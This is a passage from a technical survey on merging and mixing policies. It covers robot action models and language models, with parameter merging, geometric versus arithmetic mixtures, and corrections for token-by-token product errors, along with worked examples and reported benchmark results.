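For two experts, this is the equal-weight case of the gap from the two-parameter network in the previous section. If all experts share one interface, every dₜ − d̄ is zero and the merged policy takes exactly the average action. Otherwise, it takes the average action only if the terms happen to cancel.

Suppose one expert has d = 1 and h = 1, and another has d = 2 and h = 1/2. Both output z, but the merged policy outputs 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 times z. If both experts would move the arm 40 cm, the merged policy moves it 45 cm. In a real policy, the hidden layers are nonlinear, so sharing the interface removes only part of the gap.

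PolicyWeave trains each expert on its own task while keeping the base model's interface fixed. The experts differ only in their low-rank adaptation (LoRA) updates, which are compact changes to the action model's hidden layers. Standard merging methods can then combine these updates into one static network for all tasks.

PolicyWeave can also choose experts afresh for each episode. The base model processes the instruction and the first camera images, and each expert receives a score in each of eight attention layers:

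score = ‖ΔW·H‖² / (‖ΔW‖²·‖H‖²)

Here H is the layer's representation of the instruction and images, and ΔW is the expert's change to the matrix that computes the layer's attention keys. The score measures how strongly this input activates the change, regardless of the size of either. PolicyWeave ranks the experts by their total scores, then repeats the ranking with each layer left out in turn. If the same expert always comes first, it runs alone. Otherwise PolicyWeave goes down the original ranking until it has included every expert that came first in any ranking, and averages the included experts' updates, weighted by score. The resulting parameters stay fixed for the episode.

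Zhang and colleagues tested this on 18 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, with 50 demonstrations and 50 test episodes per task. Sharing the interface did not weaken the separate experts, which succeeded 65.6% of the time with the shared interface and 64.1% with their own. Sharing also raised the average success rate of four static merging methods from 17.0% to 52.8%. The setup favoured the separate interfaces, since the researchers loaded the correct normalisation for each task by hand.

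The next table gives success rates with the shared interface, before and after reinforcement learning. The experts trained on their own tasks, while the jointly trained policy trained on all 18 tasks for a similar total number of reinforcement learning steps.

| Policy | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Separate experts | 65.6% | 76.2% |
| One policy trained jointly | 58.1% | 60.7% |
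| Plain parameter average | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| Best static merge | 58.9% | 62.8% |
| PolicyWeave | 64.7% | 74.1% |

PolicyWeave's results are mostly evidence about selecting an expert, because it chose a single expert in 98.6% of episodes before reinforcement learning and 98.8% after, and the robot then runs that expert's parameters unchanged. The static merges better show what averaging keeps. They retained most of the skill the experts learned from demonstrations but less of what reinforcement learning added. The best static merge gained 3.9 points from reinforcement learning, while the separate experts gained 10.6.

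A mismatched interface visibly affects the robot's movements. In one scene, where the task was to move an object from a counter to a stove, the robot's mobile base drifted 54.1 cm in 160 steps under a plain average of experts with separate interfaces. With a shared interface, the base stayed within 0.1 cm of its starting point. Normalisation and the encoder matter most. Giving individual experts the base model's normalisation, with everything else unchanged, cut their success rate from 64.1% to 12.3%. Using an averaged encoder cut it to 17.1%, but an averaged decoder cut it only to 60.4%.

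Accumulated errors show up most clearly on LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer tasks. Without a shared interface, all four static methods scored 0%. With one, they completed between 14.0% and 28.2% of episodes, although the highest share of goals met at any one time in an episode averaged 54–61%. In a task that involved turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, all four met half of the goals on average and never completed the task. PolicyWeave completed 75.4% of episodes, compared with 80.8% for the separate experts.

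Several LIBERO-10 tasks share objects, which makes it harder to identify the right expert. PolicyWeave merged two or more experts in 33 of the 500 episodes and succeeded in 63.6% of these, compared with 36.4% when running only the top-ranked expert. But merging the top two experts in every episode gave a 66.2% success rate overall, lower than the 73.2% from always using the top one. Averaging may therefore help when the choice of expert is uncertain, though 33 episodes is a small sample.

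### RETAIN: interpolating with the pretrained policy

Merging can also protect abilities a policy had before fine-tuning. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a generalist policy on one new task, then interpolates between the pretrained parameters, weighted by 1 − α, and the fine-tuned ones, weighted by α.

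They tested the method, RETAIN, on a real robot arm with two new tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting plates in a rack. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 70–80% in the scene where they recorded the demonstrations, but 30–50% on average when they changed the objects, background or camera position. In the changed scenes, RETAIN scored close to 80% on the whiteboard task and over 60% on the plates. It also matched the pretrained policy in 44 trials covering 17 other instructions. Each score on the new tasks comes from ten trials per scene, with partial credit for unfinished attempts.

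The best merging weight, α, differed between the real robot and LIBERO. On the real robot, Yadav and colleagues tried α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in one changed scene, then used the best value in two others. The best value was 0.5 in three of four cases and 0.75 in the fourth. In LIBERO, the best values were between 0.7 and 0.9, and policies too close to the pretrained one scored near zero on the new task. One likely reason for the difference is that the LIBERO generalist had less to contribute, because it was trained on about 5,300 recorded episodes, compared with 76,000 for the real robot's generalist. In tests on the plates task, RETAIN's advantage in changed scenes grew with the amount of pretraining data.

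Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate is a simpler way to stay near the pretrained policy. In simulation, this preserved more general ability but gave worse results in changed scenes. Fine-tuning follows a strongly curved path through parameter space, so the merged policy is not just an earlier checkpoint.

RETAIN can also add skills in sequence. The next round of fine-tuning starts from the merged network, so an α of 0.5 halves only the newest change and leaves the earlier ones in place. The merged policy learned the plates task and then the whiteboard task, and did better on both than a policy trained in the same order on a mix of old and new data without merging.

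### ResMerge: comparing corrections before merging

PolicyWeave makes experts easier to merge, but some pairs may still need to stay separate. *ResMerge* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for such pairs before merging. It freezes a pretrained policy and uses reinforcement learning to train a small correction for each new task, which the robot adds to the pretrained policy's action. Merging the corrections saves storage, but similar tasks can require opposite corrections, so the test compares the corrections rather than the tasks.

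For 2,000 recorded observations, it computes the two corrections u and v and takes two averages:

direction = average of (u·v) / (‖u‖·‖v‖)

magnitude = average of 2·min(‖u‖, ‖v‖) / (‖u‖ + ‖v‖)

Their product, called residual-field consistency, lies between −1 and 1. If two corrections always point the same way but one is three times as large, they score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Equal and opposite corrections score −1, and averaging them would leave no correction. On the real robot, a score of at least 0.5 leads to a merge.

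The robot, an arm with a multi-fingered hand, first learned to pinch a cube and put it in a box, then to do the same with an apple. ResMerge merged the corrections for these two tasks, which scored 0.81 against each other. The third task was to grip a steel cup with the whole hand and put it on a plate. Its correction scored only 0.01 against the merged one, and the analysis classed 96.6% of states as dangerous, compared with 1.25% for the first pair, so ResMerge kept it separate. The correction for a plastic cup then scored 0.50 against the one for the steel cup, with 6.6% dangerous states, which was just enough for ResMerge to merge them. The final two corrections averaged 72.5% success on the four tasks, compared with 78.75% for four separate corrections.

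Zhu and colleagues did not run forced merges on the robot, so nobody knows how the rejected one would have performed. In simulation, merging every correction gave 21% success on ten tasks, while merging only those that passed the test gave 78%. The separate corrections had scored 36%, but averaging alone does not account for the rise from 36% to 78%, because more reinforcement learning follows each merge.

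Because the test compares actions and the merge averages parameters, networks can agree on every action and still merge badly, as the settings (2, 2) and (−2, −2) showed. The result also depended heavily on the network's design. Low-rank corrections reached the 78%, while corrections from an ordinary network, which also started at 36%, fell to 14% after merging and further training.

### Retained skills and new ones

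Most of these experiments test merged policies on tasks that at least one specialist had already learned. PolicyWeave, for example, assumes that its set of experts covers the requested task. Such tasks are a demanding test of retention because the specialists' skills rarely transfer by themselves. When Fu and colleagues ran each LIBERO specialist on the other groups of tasks, it scored 0%. But a high score shows only that the merged policy kept a skill that a specialist already had.

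RETAIN comes closer to producing a new behaviour. In changed scenes, its merged policy beat both the pretrained policy, which had not trained on the task, and the fine-tuned policy, which had trained on it in only one setting. However, the demonstrations had already shown the task itself.

Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *χ₀*, found a comparable gain within a single task, hanging shirts on a rack. They split the demonstrations into subsets, trained a policy on each and averaged the policies' parameters. The merged policies succeeded more often than both the best single-subset policy and a policy trained on all the demonstrations. They leave open whether this would work for policies trained on different tasks.

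Robots can also perform new sequences of old skills by running experts one after another. *RoboCoach* (2026) tested four sequences absent from training, such as pressing two buttons in reverse order. Success ranged from 15% to 65% and averaged 35%, while a single-policy baseline failed at all four. Chaining experts reorders movements but does not blend two experts into a movement that neither would make.

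## Mixing token or action probabilities step by step

Mixing outputs requires only that the specialists share a set of actions, so it works across different sizes and architectures, whereas merging requires networks whose parameters correspond. Language models share a set of actions if they use the same token vocabulary. For models with different vocabularies, *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the probabilities of single bytes instead.

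The behaviours that mixing can reach depend on whether the random choice happens once or at every step, which kind of average is used, and whether the formula applies to single tokens or to whole responses.

### One coin toss per episode or one per step

Suppose an agent moves along a line, and the library holds one policy that always steps left and one that always steps right. If the agent tosses a fair coin once at the start and follows the chosen policy for n steps, it ends up n places to one side. If it tosses the coin again before every step, all 2ⁿ sequences of left and right are equally likely, and only two of them go the same way throughout, so it ends up n places away with probability 2¹⁻ⁿ. With a charging station ten steps away on each side, an agent that tosses once always reaches a station in ten steps, while an agent that tosses at every step does so about 0.2% of the time.

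Tossing the coin at every step also produces zigzag paths that neither policy takes. After ten steps the agent is back where it started with probability 252/1024, or about 25%. It never ends there under any per-episode mixture of the two policies.

Per-episode mixing reaches exactly the occupancy measures on the straight line between those of the two policies. The mixture's expected return under any reward is the weighted average of the two policies' expected returns, so it cannot beat the better one. Chan and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to language models when a mixture picks one model per response, because its expected accuracy is the weighted average of the models' accuracies. Per-step mixing can do better than both policies or worse than both. If the reward is 1 for ending at the starting point, both specialists score 0 and the even mixture scores 0.25. If the reward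 is 1 for reaching a station, both specialists score 1 and the even mixture scores 0.002.

A proof in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) shows where the extra behaviours come from. Instead of tossing coins during the episode, the agent could toss one in advance for every state and time step. Each set of results defines a complete deterministic policy, so per-step mixing has the same occupancy measure as choosing one of these policies at random at the start. The library contains only two of these policies, but the per-step mixture includes all of them.

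The three-state example showed that the reverse conversion is possible. One memoryless policy can match a coin toss that picks a specialist before the start if, in each state, it weights each specialist by how often that specialist gets there. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) proves that, with discounting, every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure. On the line, the counterpart tosses a fair coin at the starting point, then always goes right when it is to the right of that point and left when it is to the left.

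In a per-response mixture of language models, the weight of specialist i at each token is λᵢ times the probability that it would have written the text so far, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. If two specialists start with equal weights and one was nine times as likely to write the first sentence, its weight for the next token is 0.9. As the text grows, a per-response mixture therefore tends to put most of its weight on one specialist, while a per-token mixture keeps both weights at one half throughout.

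*Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this randomness to save computation. Picking model i with probability λᵢ and drawing one token from it produces token v with probability λ₁·π₁(v) + … + λₙ·πₙ(v), which is exactly the averaged probability. Only one model therefore has to run for each token. In their tests, this was 1.78 to 2.68 times faster than running every model and averaging.

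*Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* proves that if several policies are all optimal for the same reward, any per-step mixture of them is also optimal. The process must be unichain, meaning that under any policy the agent ends up circulating within a single group of states. The charging station example does not meet this condition if the agent stays at whichever station it reaches.

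### Arithmetic and geometric mixtures

So far the mixtures have been arithmetic: they average probabilities. A geometric mixture multiplies them instead:

π(a) ∝ π₁(a)^λ₁ · π₂(a)^λ₂ · … · πₙ(a)^λₙ

The coefficients again sum to one, and the sign ∝ means the products still need rescaling to sum to one. Averaging logits gives the same result, because a logit is a log probability plus a constant. The table below shows both mixtures, with equal weights, for two specialists that strongly prefer different actions.

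| Action | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Arithmetic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.339 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.090 | 0.322 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.455 | 0.339 |

Action B is not the most likely action for either specialist, but both give it a non-negligible probability, and the geometric mixture more than triples that probability. If the two entries of 0.01 were zero, the geometric mixture would put all its probability on B, while the arithmetic mixture would hardly change.

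An arithmetic mixture can take any action that at least one specialist allows, while a geometric mixture can take only actions that all of them allow. The always-left and always-right policies therefore have no geometric mixture. Language models rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, but in a geometric mixture a very small probability from one model has almost the same effect. *When to Ensemble* (2025) uses this effect to sharpen averages that are too flat because different models split the same word into different tokens.

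Chan and colleagues place the arithmetic and geometric mixtures in one family of generalised means, which also includes the minimum and maximum of the probabilities. The geometric mixture is the policy π that minimises the weighted sum of KL(π ‖ πᵢ), which is large if π often does something that specialist i rarely does. The arithmetic mixture minimises the weighted sum of KL(πᵢ ‖ π), which is large if π rarely does something that specialist i often does.

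### Measured comparisons

*LAPO* (Gan and Zhu, 2026) compared the two on 500 held-out school maths problems. It mixed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with a copy fine-tuned on demonstrations. A problem counted as solved only if the answer was correct and in a required template. The original model never used the template, so it solved none of the problems. The fine-tuned copy used it 90.8% of the time but solved only 39.8% of the problems.

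| Weight on the fine-tuned copy | Solved, logits averaged | Solved, probabilities averaged | Template, logits averaged | Template, probabilities averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17.6% | 0.6% | 32.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | 50.4% | 3.0% | 80.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 55.6% | 47.2% | 89.2% | 75.0% |
| 0.6 | 47.6% | 50.6% | 81.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.7 | 45.4% | 46.2% | 87.8% | 91.0% |

Both mixtures beat the fine-tuned copy by a wide margin, which suggests that the original model could do the maths but did not present the answers properly. The sudden jump under probability averaging is probably due to greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Gan and Zhu use it in their main experiments. Suppose the original model gives a template token a probability of 0.01 and an alternative 0.99, while the copy gives them 0.9999 and 0.0001. With a weight of 0.4 on the copy, the template token gets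 0.41 in the arithmetic mixture and is not picked. In the geometric mixture it gets 0.72 and is picked, because the copy gives the alternative a probability close to zero.

The best solve rates, 55.6% and 50.6%, are only five points apart, and the best weights were chosen on the same 500 problems used to measure those rates. At weights of 0.6 and 0.7, probability averaging was slightly ahead. However, Gan and Zhu found a similar gap when they used the mixtures during reinforcement learning, with a larger model and a different set of maths problems. Logit averaging started about 11 points higher and then stayed 2 to 5 points ahead.

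They also mixed the fine-tuned copy with a policy they had trained by reinforcement learning. On one problem about the radius of a circle, the copy made an algebra mistake, the trained policy got the right radius but never put it in the template, and the equal mixture got the right radius and put it in the template. Across nine combinations of model size and dataset, the equal logit average solved the most problems in five and the trained policy alone in four. Three of those four were the three model sizes on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where the trained policy already used the format at least 94.5% of the time, so adding the copy could do little to improve its formatting.

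Geometric mixing is not always better. *Information from coincidences* (2026) mixed the predictions that GPT-2, an early language model, made from three wordings of the same question. The geometric mixture predicted the right token better for colours and chemical symbols, the arithmetic mixture did better for capital cities and sums, and a small test on planets was inconclusive. For capitals, one wording worked much better than the others. When one predictor is good and the others are unsure, an arithmetic mixture keeps much of the good predictor's confidence, whereas a geometric mixture reduces it more.

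Chan and colleagues tested mixtures of whole responses on five tasks, including database queries and maths problems. Mixtures that favour agreement, such as the product and the minimum, generally did better than averaging the probabilities, and they improved on the best single model on every task except MMLU.

### The product that combines rewards

Geometric mixtures have a further advantage if the specialists come from training with a KL penalty. The optimal specialist for reward rᵢ is πᵢ(y) = π₀(y)·exp(rᵢ(y)/β)/Zᵢ, where y is a whole response. Raising each specialist to the power of its weight wᵢ and multiplying gives

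π₁(y)^w₁ · … · πₙ(y)^wₙ ∝ π₀(y)^(w₁ + … + wₙ) · exp((w₁·r₁(y) + … + wₙ·rₙ(y))/β)

The constants Zᵢ do not depend on y, so they cancel in the rescaling. If the weights sum to one, the reference policy keeps an exponent of one, and the right-hand side is exactly the optimal policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. A user who wants a new trade-off can therefore get the policy that retraining would produce without having to retrain.

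The three answers from the first section provide a check. Their reference probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the optimal specialist had probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. A second specialist with the opposite rewards, 2, 1 and 0, has probabilities of 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02. The average reward is 1 for every answer, so the reference policy is optimal for a user who weights the two rewards equally. The geometric mixture matches it, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the arithmetic mixture gives 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18.

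The formula holds only if the specialists are optimal and share the same reference policy and penalty strength β. If one specialist trained with half the β of the others, its reward counts double in the mixture.

Multi-objective decoding, the method of Shi and colleagues, turns the formula into a rule for writing text. Sampling from the product directly would require a sum over all possible responses. They avoid it by asking for a single response instead: the one most probable under the reference policy among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. They prove that, for a suitable threshold, the response with the largest product solves this problem, and finding the largest product takes no rescaling. Searching all responses is still impossible, so they build the response greedily. The next token is the s that maximises

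π₁(s | text so far)^w₁ · … · πₙ(s | text so far)^wₙ

This is the token with the highest weighted average of logits. The rule needs no reward model, and the specialists only have to share a vocabulary. Shi and colleagues also cover other penalties. For example, if the penalty is KL(π₀ ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π₀), their general formula replaces the product with a weighted harmonic mean, which further penalizes tokens to which one specialist assigns a low probability.

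### Why the token-by-token product misses the target

The proof concerns products over whole responses, but a decoder normally multiplies probabilities one token at a time and rescales at each step. *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) shows with a two-token example that the results differ. Two equally weighted specialists both choose 0 as the first token with probability 3/8 and 1 with probability 5/8. After 0, both choose − or + with equal probability. After 1, the first specialist chooses + with probability 0.9, and the second chooses − with probability 0.9.

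| Response | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Whole-response product | Token-by-token product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 − | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 0 + | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 − | 1/16 | 9/16 | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| 1 + | 9/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 5/16 |

Both specialists start with 1 in 5/8 of cases, so the token-by-token rule does too, but the correct share is 1/2. After a first token of 1, the specialists disagree about the second token. The square root of the product of their probabilities is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for each second token, or 0.6 in total. After a first token of 0, the total is 1. Since 5/8 × 0.6 equals 3/8 × 1, the two first tokens should be equally likely. The token-by-token rule chooses the first token before taking this disagreement into account, then rescales the second-token total from 0.6 to 1, so the disagreement never lowers the probability of starting with 1.

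The same numbers arise from two rewards and a uniform reference policy. Both rewards are zero if the first token is 0, and they are exact opposites if it is 1. Each specialist favours 1 as the first token because it can follow it with the second token that earns its own reward. If a user weights the rewards equally, they cancel, so starting with 1 gains nothing and the best policy is the uniform reference.

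To be exact, the rule would have to multiply each token's score by the product summed over every possible continuation. This sum is closely related to the soft value functions that a later section combines. Without it, the token-by-token product is correct only if the rescaling factors along each response multiply to the same number for every response. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) reaches a parallel condition for training objectives that set a separate target for each token.

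Chan and colleagues show that multiplying text probabilities token by token can give different results from multiplying the probabilities of whole responses. They gave GPT-2 the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and multiplied the two sets of probabilities, which should favour people who are both. The token-by-token product gave too much weight to bland endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". They then scored 200 completions under a single prompt that asked for a physicist and author. These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-response product and only 0.090 with the token-by-token product.

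The size of the error depends on how much the specialists disagree. Kurennoy and colleagues report lower bounds on the average KL divergence between the token-by-token product and its target. For specialists in accuracy and brevity on maths problems, the bounds ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, depending on the weights. For specialists in helpfulness and harmlessness, they ranged from 0.06 to 0.28.

### Correcting the error after generation

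The decoder already computes the rescaling totals needed for a correction. Their product along a response, ρ, is never more than 1 and shrinks each time the specialists disagree. In the example, ρ is 1 for responses that start with 0 and 0.6 for those that start with 1. The target probability of a response is proportional to its token-by-token probability times ρ.

Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a correction that applies Metropolis–Hastings, a standard sampling method, to this ratio. The decoder writes M responses independently and takes the first as the current one. It then goes through the others in order and replaces the current response with probability

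min(1, ρ_new / ρ_current)

A new response always replaces the current one if it has less disagreement, but only sometimes if it has more. The output is the response that is current at the end.

In the two-token example, the first response starts with 1 with probability 5/8. If it does, the second starts with 0 with probability 3/8 and always replaces it. If the first starts with 0, the second starts with 1 with probability 5/8 and replaces it with probability 0.6, which also makes 3/8. After this one update, the probability of a response that starts with 1 is

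5/8 × 5/8 + 3/8 × 3/8 = 17/32

The error has fallen from 1/8 to 1/32, and each further candidate divides it by four again.

A common alternative, importance resampling, picks one of the M responses with probability proportional to ρ. With two candidates it gives 0.566 in the example, compared with 0.531 for Metropolis–Hastings. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that, for any number of candidates, the output distribution of Metropolis–Hastings is at least as close to the target as that of resampling, under KL in either direction and a wide class of other measures. With two or more candidates it is strictly closer under KL, unless the token-by-token product was already correct.

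The proof pairs the two methods on the same candidates so that, whenever they choose differently, Metropolis–Hastings returns the response with the larger ρ. This helps because a small pool still contains too many responses with a small ρ. Always returning the response with the largest ρ would overcorrect. With three candidates in the example, the returned response would start with 1 only 24% of the time, which is further from one half than the uncorrected 62.5%.

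Kurennoy and colleagues measured the error exactly by using three random policies over a vocabulary of four tokens, which is small enough for a computer to list every response. The table shows the average KL divergence from the target. The policies put most of their probability on a few tokens in the "peaked" setting and spread it out in the "flat" setting.

| Setting | Tokens | No correction | After one update | Error removed | After eight updates |
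|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6 | 0.154 | 0.022 | 85.9% | below 0.0001 |
| Peaked | 6 | 0.603 | 0.181 | 70.0% | 0.0089 |
| Flat | 6 | 0.034 | 0.0017 | 95.0% | below 0.0001 |
| Short | 3 | 0.042 | 0.0024 | 94.4% | below 0.0001 |
| Long | 10 | 0.270 | 0.060 | 77.6% | 0.0008 |

The gains were modest for full-length answers from a small language model. On maths problems, using three candidates raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points over the uncorrected mixture and shortened answers by 11 to 26 tokens. Generating the three in parallel roughly tripled the total amount of text but increased the waiting time by only 16–20%. Resampling did about as well as Metropolis–Hastings, so the proven difference between the two methods was too small to notice. For accuracy alone, a majority vote is the better choice. Among 17 candidates, it beat Metropolis–Hastings by 1.2 to 1.6 points, though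 its answers were longer.

### Imperfect specialists and long responses

On conversations, the correction made answers more harmless and less helpful, and at two of the three weightings it lowered the weighted sum of the two scores. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees an improvement only on the penalised objective and only for optimal specialists. But Kurennoy and colleagues also prove that slightly imperfect specialists can combine into a very bad mixture.

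Their construction has three possible answers. With one choice of its parameter, the specialists' probabilities are about (0.99, 0.000001, 0.01) and (0.000001, 0.99, 0.01). Each specialist gives the third answer only 1%, but gives the other's preferred answer almost no probability, so the equal geometric mixture gives the third answer 83%. Suppose these specialists are slightly wrong, and the optimal ones have the two small probabilities swapped. The correct mixture then splits almost evenly between the first two answers and gives the third a probability of about five in a million. The faulty specialists still look nearly perfect on their own rewards, since each misplaces only 1% of its probability. Sampling more accurately from their product would not help, because the product itself is wrong. The danger is greatest when a mixture concentrates on answers that every specialist rarely gives,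 since errors on those answers have little effect in training.

Length is a separate obstacle, because a selection rule can only return a response that the decoder has written. Suppose a response consists of N copies of the two-token example in a row. About half of the copies start with 1 in a typical response from the target, compared with about five eighths in one from the token-by-token product. As N grows, responses typical of the target become exponentially rare among the candidates. The number of candidates needed grows roughly as e^(0.032·N), which is about 25 for 100 copies, 640 for 200 and 400,000 for 400. Even with that many, the theoretical error is around one half, measured as the share of probability in the wrong place. No other way of choosing among finished responses could do substantially better, even with full knowledge of the target.

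Sequential Monte Carlo, which Chan and colleagues use, intervenes while the text is being written. It extends several partial responses at once, weights them by the same rescaling totals, and occasionally replaces those with low weights by copies of those with high ones. This can eliminate a partial response soon after a disagreement occurs, but it can't anticipate later disagreements. As the number of partial responses grows without limit, the method converges to the whole-response product. Kurennoy and colleagues compared it with Metropolis–Hastings and a third method on 23 small problems, with equal computation for each method. Metropolis–Hastings had the lowest estimated error on 17 of them. Responses in those problems were at most ten tokens long, so the ranking may change for responses of several hundred tokens, where removing bad beginnings early should save much more computation.

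## Mixing continuous actions and diffusion policies

When actions are real numbers, such as steering angles or joint speeds, a policy gives a probability density over them. A third way of mixing policies is then to take an action from each and have the robot carry out the average, which isn't possible with tokens such as "left" and "right" because they have no midpoint. Averaging two speeds may give a sensible compromise, but averaging two routes may give an action that neither policy would ever take.

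### Two ways around an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle has to pass an obstacle that extends from −0.5 to 0.5. One policy steers to −1 and the other to +1, both with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 0.25. Each policy alone hits the obstacle 2.3% of the time. The table shows three ways to mix the two policies equally.

| Method | Resulting positions | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mixture | Two peaks, at −1 and +1 | 2.3% |
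| Geometric mixture | One peak at 0, standard deviation 0.25 | 95.4% |
| Average of one action from each policy | One peak at 0, standard deviation 0.18 | 99.5% |

The geometric mixture averages the logarithms of the two densities, −(x + 1)²/2σ² and −(x − 1)²/2σ², where σ is the standard deviation. The average is −x²/2σ² plus a constant, so the mixture is a Gaussian centred on the obstacle. Each policy's density at position 0 is only about 1/3000 of its peak, but the product of the two densities is even smaller everywhere else, so rescaling the product to a total probability of 1 makes position 0 the most likely. The arithmetic mixture avoids the obstacle as long as the vehicle keeps to the side it drew, but the vehicle may swerve from one side to the other if it draws again at every step.

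With unequal weights or precisions, the geometric mixture of two Gaussians is still a Gaussian, with its centre at

μ = (λ₁·μ₁/σ₁² + λ₂·μ₂/σ₂²) / (λ₁/σ₁² + λ₂/σ₂²)

The more precise policy therefore has more influence on the mixture's centre. If the right-hand policy had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.25, the equal mixture would centre on −0.6.

This calculation can apply separately to each joint of a body with many joints. Peng and colleagues used it in 2019 in their multiplicative compositional policies for simulated characters, with a separate network setting the exponents at every step. A component that specifies arm actions precisely and leg actions loosely can then control the arms while another controls the legs. For a new task, they kept the components fixed and trained only a new network for the exponents.

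### Averaging samples from one policy

Averaging actions can also be harmless. A flow policy turns random noise into an action through a series of small steps, so different noise can produce different actions for the same camera image. In *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) drew 16 short action sequences from the same policy for the same observation and had the simulated robot carry out their mean.

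Average success did not fall for any of the three pretrained models tested. It rose from 40.6% to 43.2% for one model on 24 humanoid tasks, stayed at 97.3% for a second on the LIBERO benchmark, and rose from 96% to 98% for a third on LIBERO's ten longer tasks. Each condition ran only once, and some humanoid tasks improved while others got worse. Moving an object from a plate to a bowl improved from 8 successes in 20 attempts to 14, while moving one from a plate to a cardboard box dropped from 9 in 20 to 4 in 21. The experiment is good evidence that averaging did no general harm, but not that it helps.

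*Much Ado About Noising*, an earlier study by Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), explains why. Averaging 64 samples on three tasks lost only 2 to 4 percentage points. The study also looked for situations with two equally good choices, such as a T-shaped block that a robot can push from either side. Even there, the policy's samples formed a single cluster, and for the block they all went to one side.

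In the obstacle example, the average of 16 actions from the left-hand policy still centres on −1, with a standard deviation of only 0.06. The average of one action from each policy centres on 0, which steers the vehicle into the obstacle. Averaging samples from one policy removes small variations around its choice, whereas averaging policies that disagree mixes the choices themselves. The vehicle would also hit the obstacle if it averaged samples from a single policy that kept both routes open. *MOSS* (2026) aims to keep different behaviours separate by tying each to a different part of the starting noise.

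### Diffusion policies and the score

A diffusion policy is trained by adding random noise to demonstrated actions. Its network learns to predict that noise from the noisy action and the robot's observation. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise until a usable action, or a short sequence of actions, remains.

Dividing this prediction by the standard deviation of the noise and reversing its sign gives an estimate of the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density. The score points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest, and its size gives the steepness. For a Gaussian with centre μ and standard deviation σ, the score is (μ − x)/σ², which points towards the centre and grows with distance from it. Flow policies predict a velocity instead, but a simple formula converts it into a score.

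The logarithm turns a product of densities into a sum, and the product's normalising constant has zero gradient, so the weighted average of two policies' scores is the score of their geometric mixture. Averaging logits likewise gives the geometric mixture of two language models. In the obstacle example, the average of (−1 − x)/σ² and (1 − x)/σ² is −x/σ², which pulls the vehicle towards 0 from both sides. Averaging works well when the policies share an option. If one policy is equally likely to pass at −1 or +1, and another at +1 or +3, the averaged score leads to +1.

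Planners that join short segments into a long route average the scores of neighbouring segments where they overlap, so the obstacle problem can arise within a single plan. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (Lee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that if one segment heads for +1 and its neighbour for −1, the scores nearly cancel and leave the shared points near 0. In a giant simulated maze, only 15–60% of one such planner's routes avoided the walls, depending on the task.

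*Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) deals with this by generating many candidate plans and keeping the most coherent ones. Lee and colleagues instead test a plan during generation by adding noise and removing it again. A plan that lies between two valid routes changes more than one that follows either route, so they steer generation towards plans that the model restores accurately.

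### Why adding scores is usually inexact

A diffusion sampler needs a score at every noise level, from pure noise down to the finished action. To sample from the product of two policies, it needs the score of the product after noise has been added, which differs from the sum of the policies' own scores at that noise level.

Two identical Gaussian policies with mean 0 and variance 1 show the difference. Their product has variance 1/2, and adding noise of variance 1 raises this to 1.5, so the correct score is −x/1.5. If the noise is added to each policy before they are combined, each has variance 2 and a score of −x/2. These scores sum to −x, which is 50% too strong because the calculation in effect counts the noise twice.

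Averaging the scores removes the error for identical policies, but not in general. For example, the equal geometric mixture of two Gaussians with variances of 1 and 3 has variance 1.5, which rises to 2.5 after adding noise of variance 1. Adding the noise before mixing gives variances of 2 and 4, whose geometric mixture has variance 2.67. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that for Gaussians with the same centre, mixing before or after adding noise gives the same result only if all the variances are equal.

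This error arises for a similar reason to the error in the token-by-token product. A noisy action could have come from many clean actions, much as an unfinished response has many possible continuations. The correct score weights each clean action by how probable it is under both policies. Each policy's score averages over the clean actions separately, so adding the scores cannot recover which actions were probable under both.

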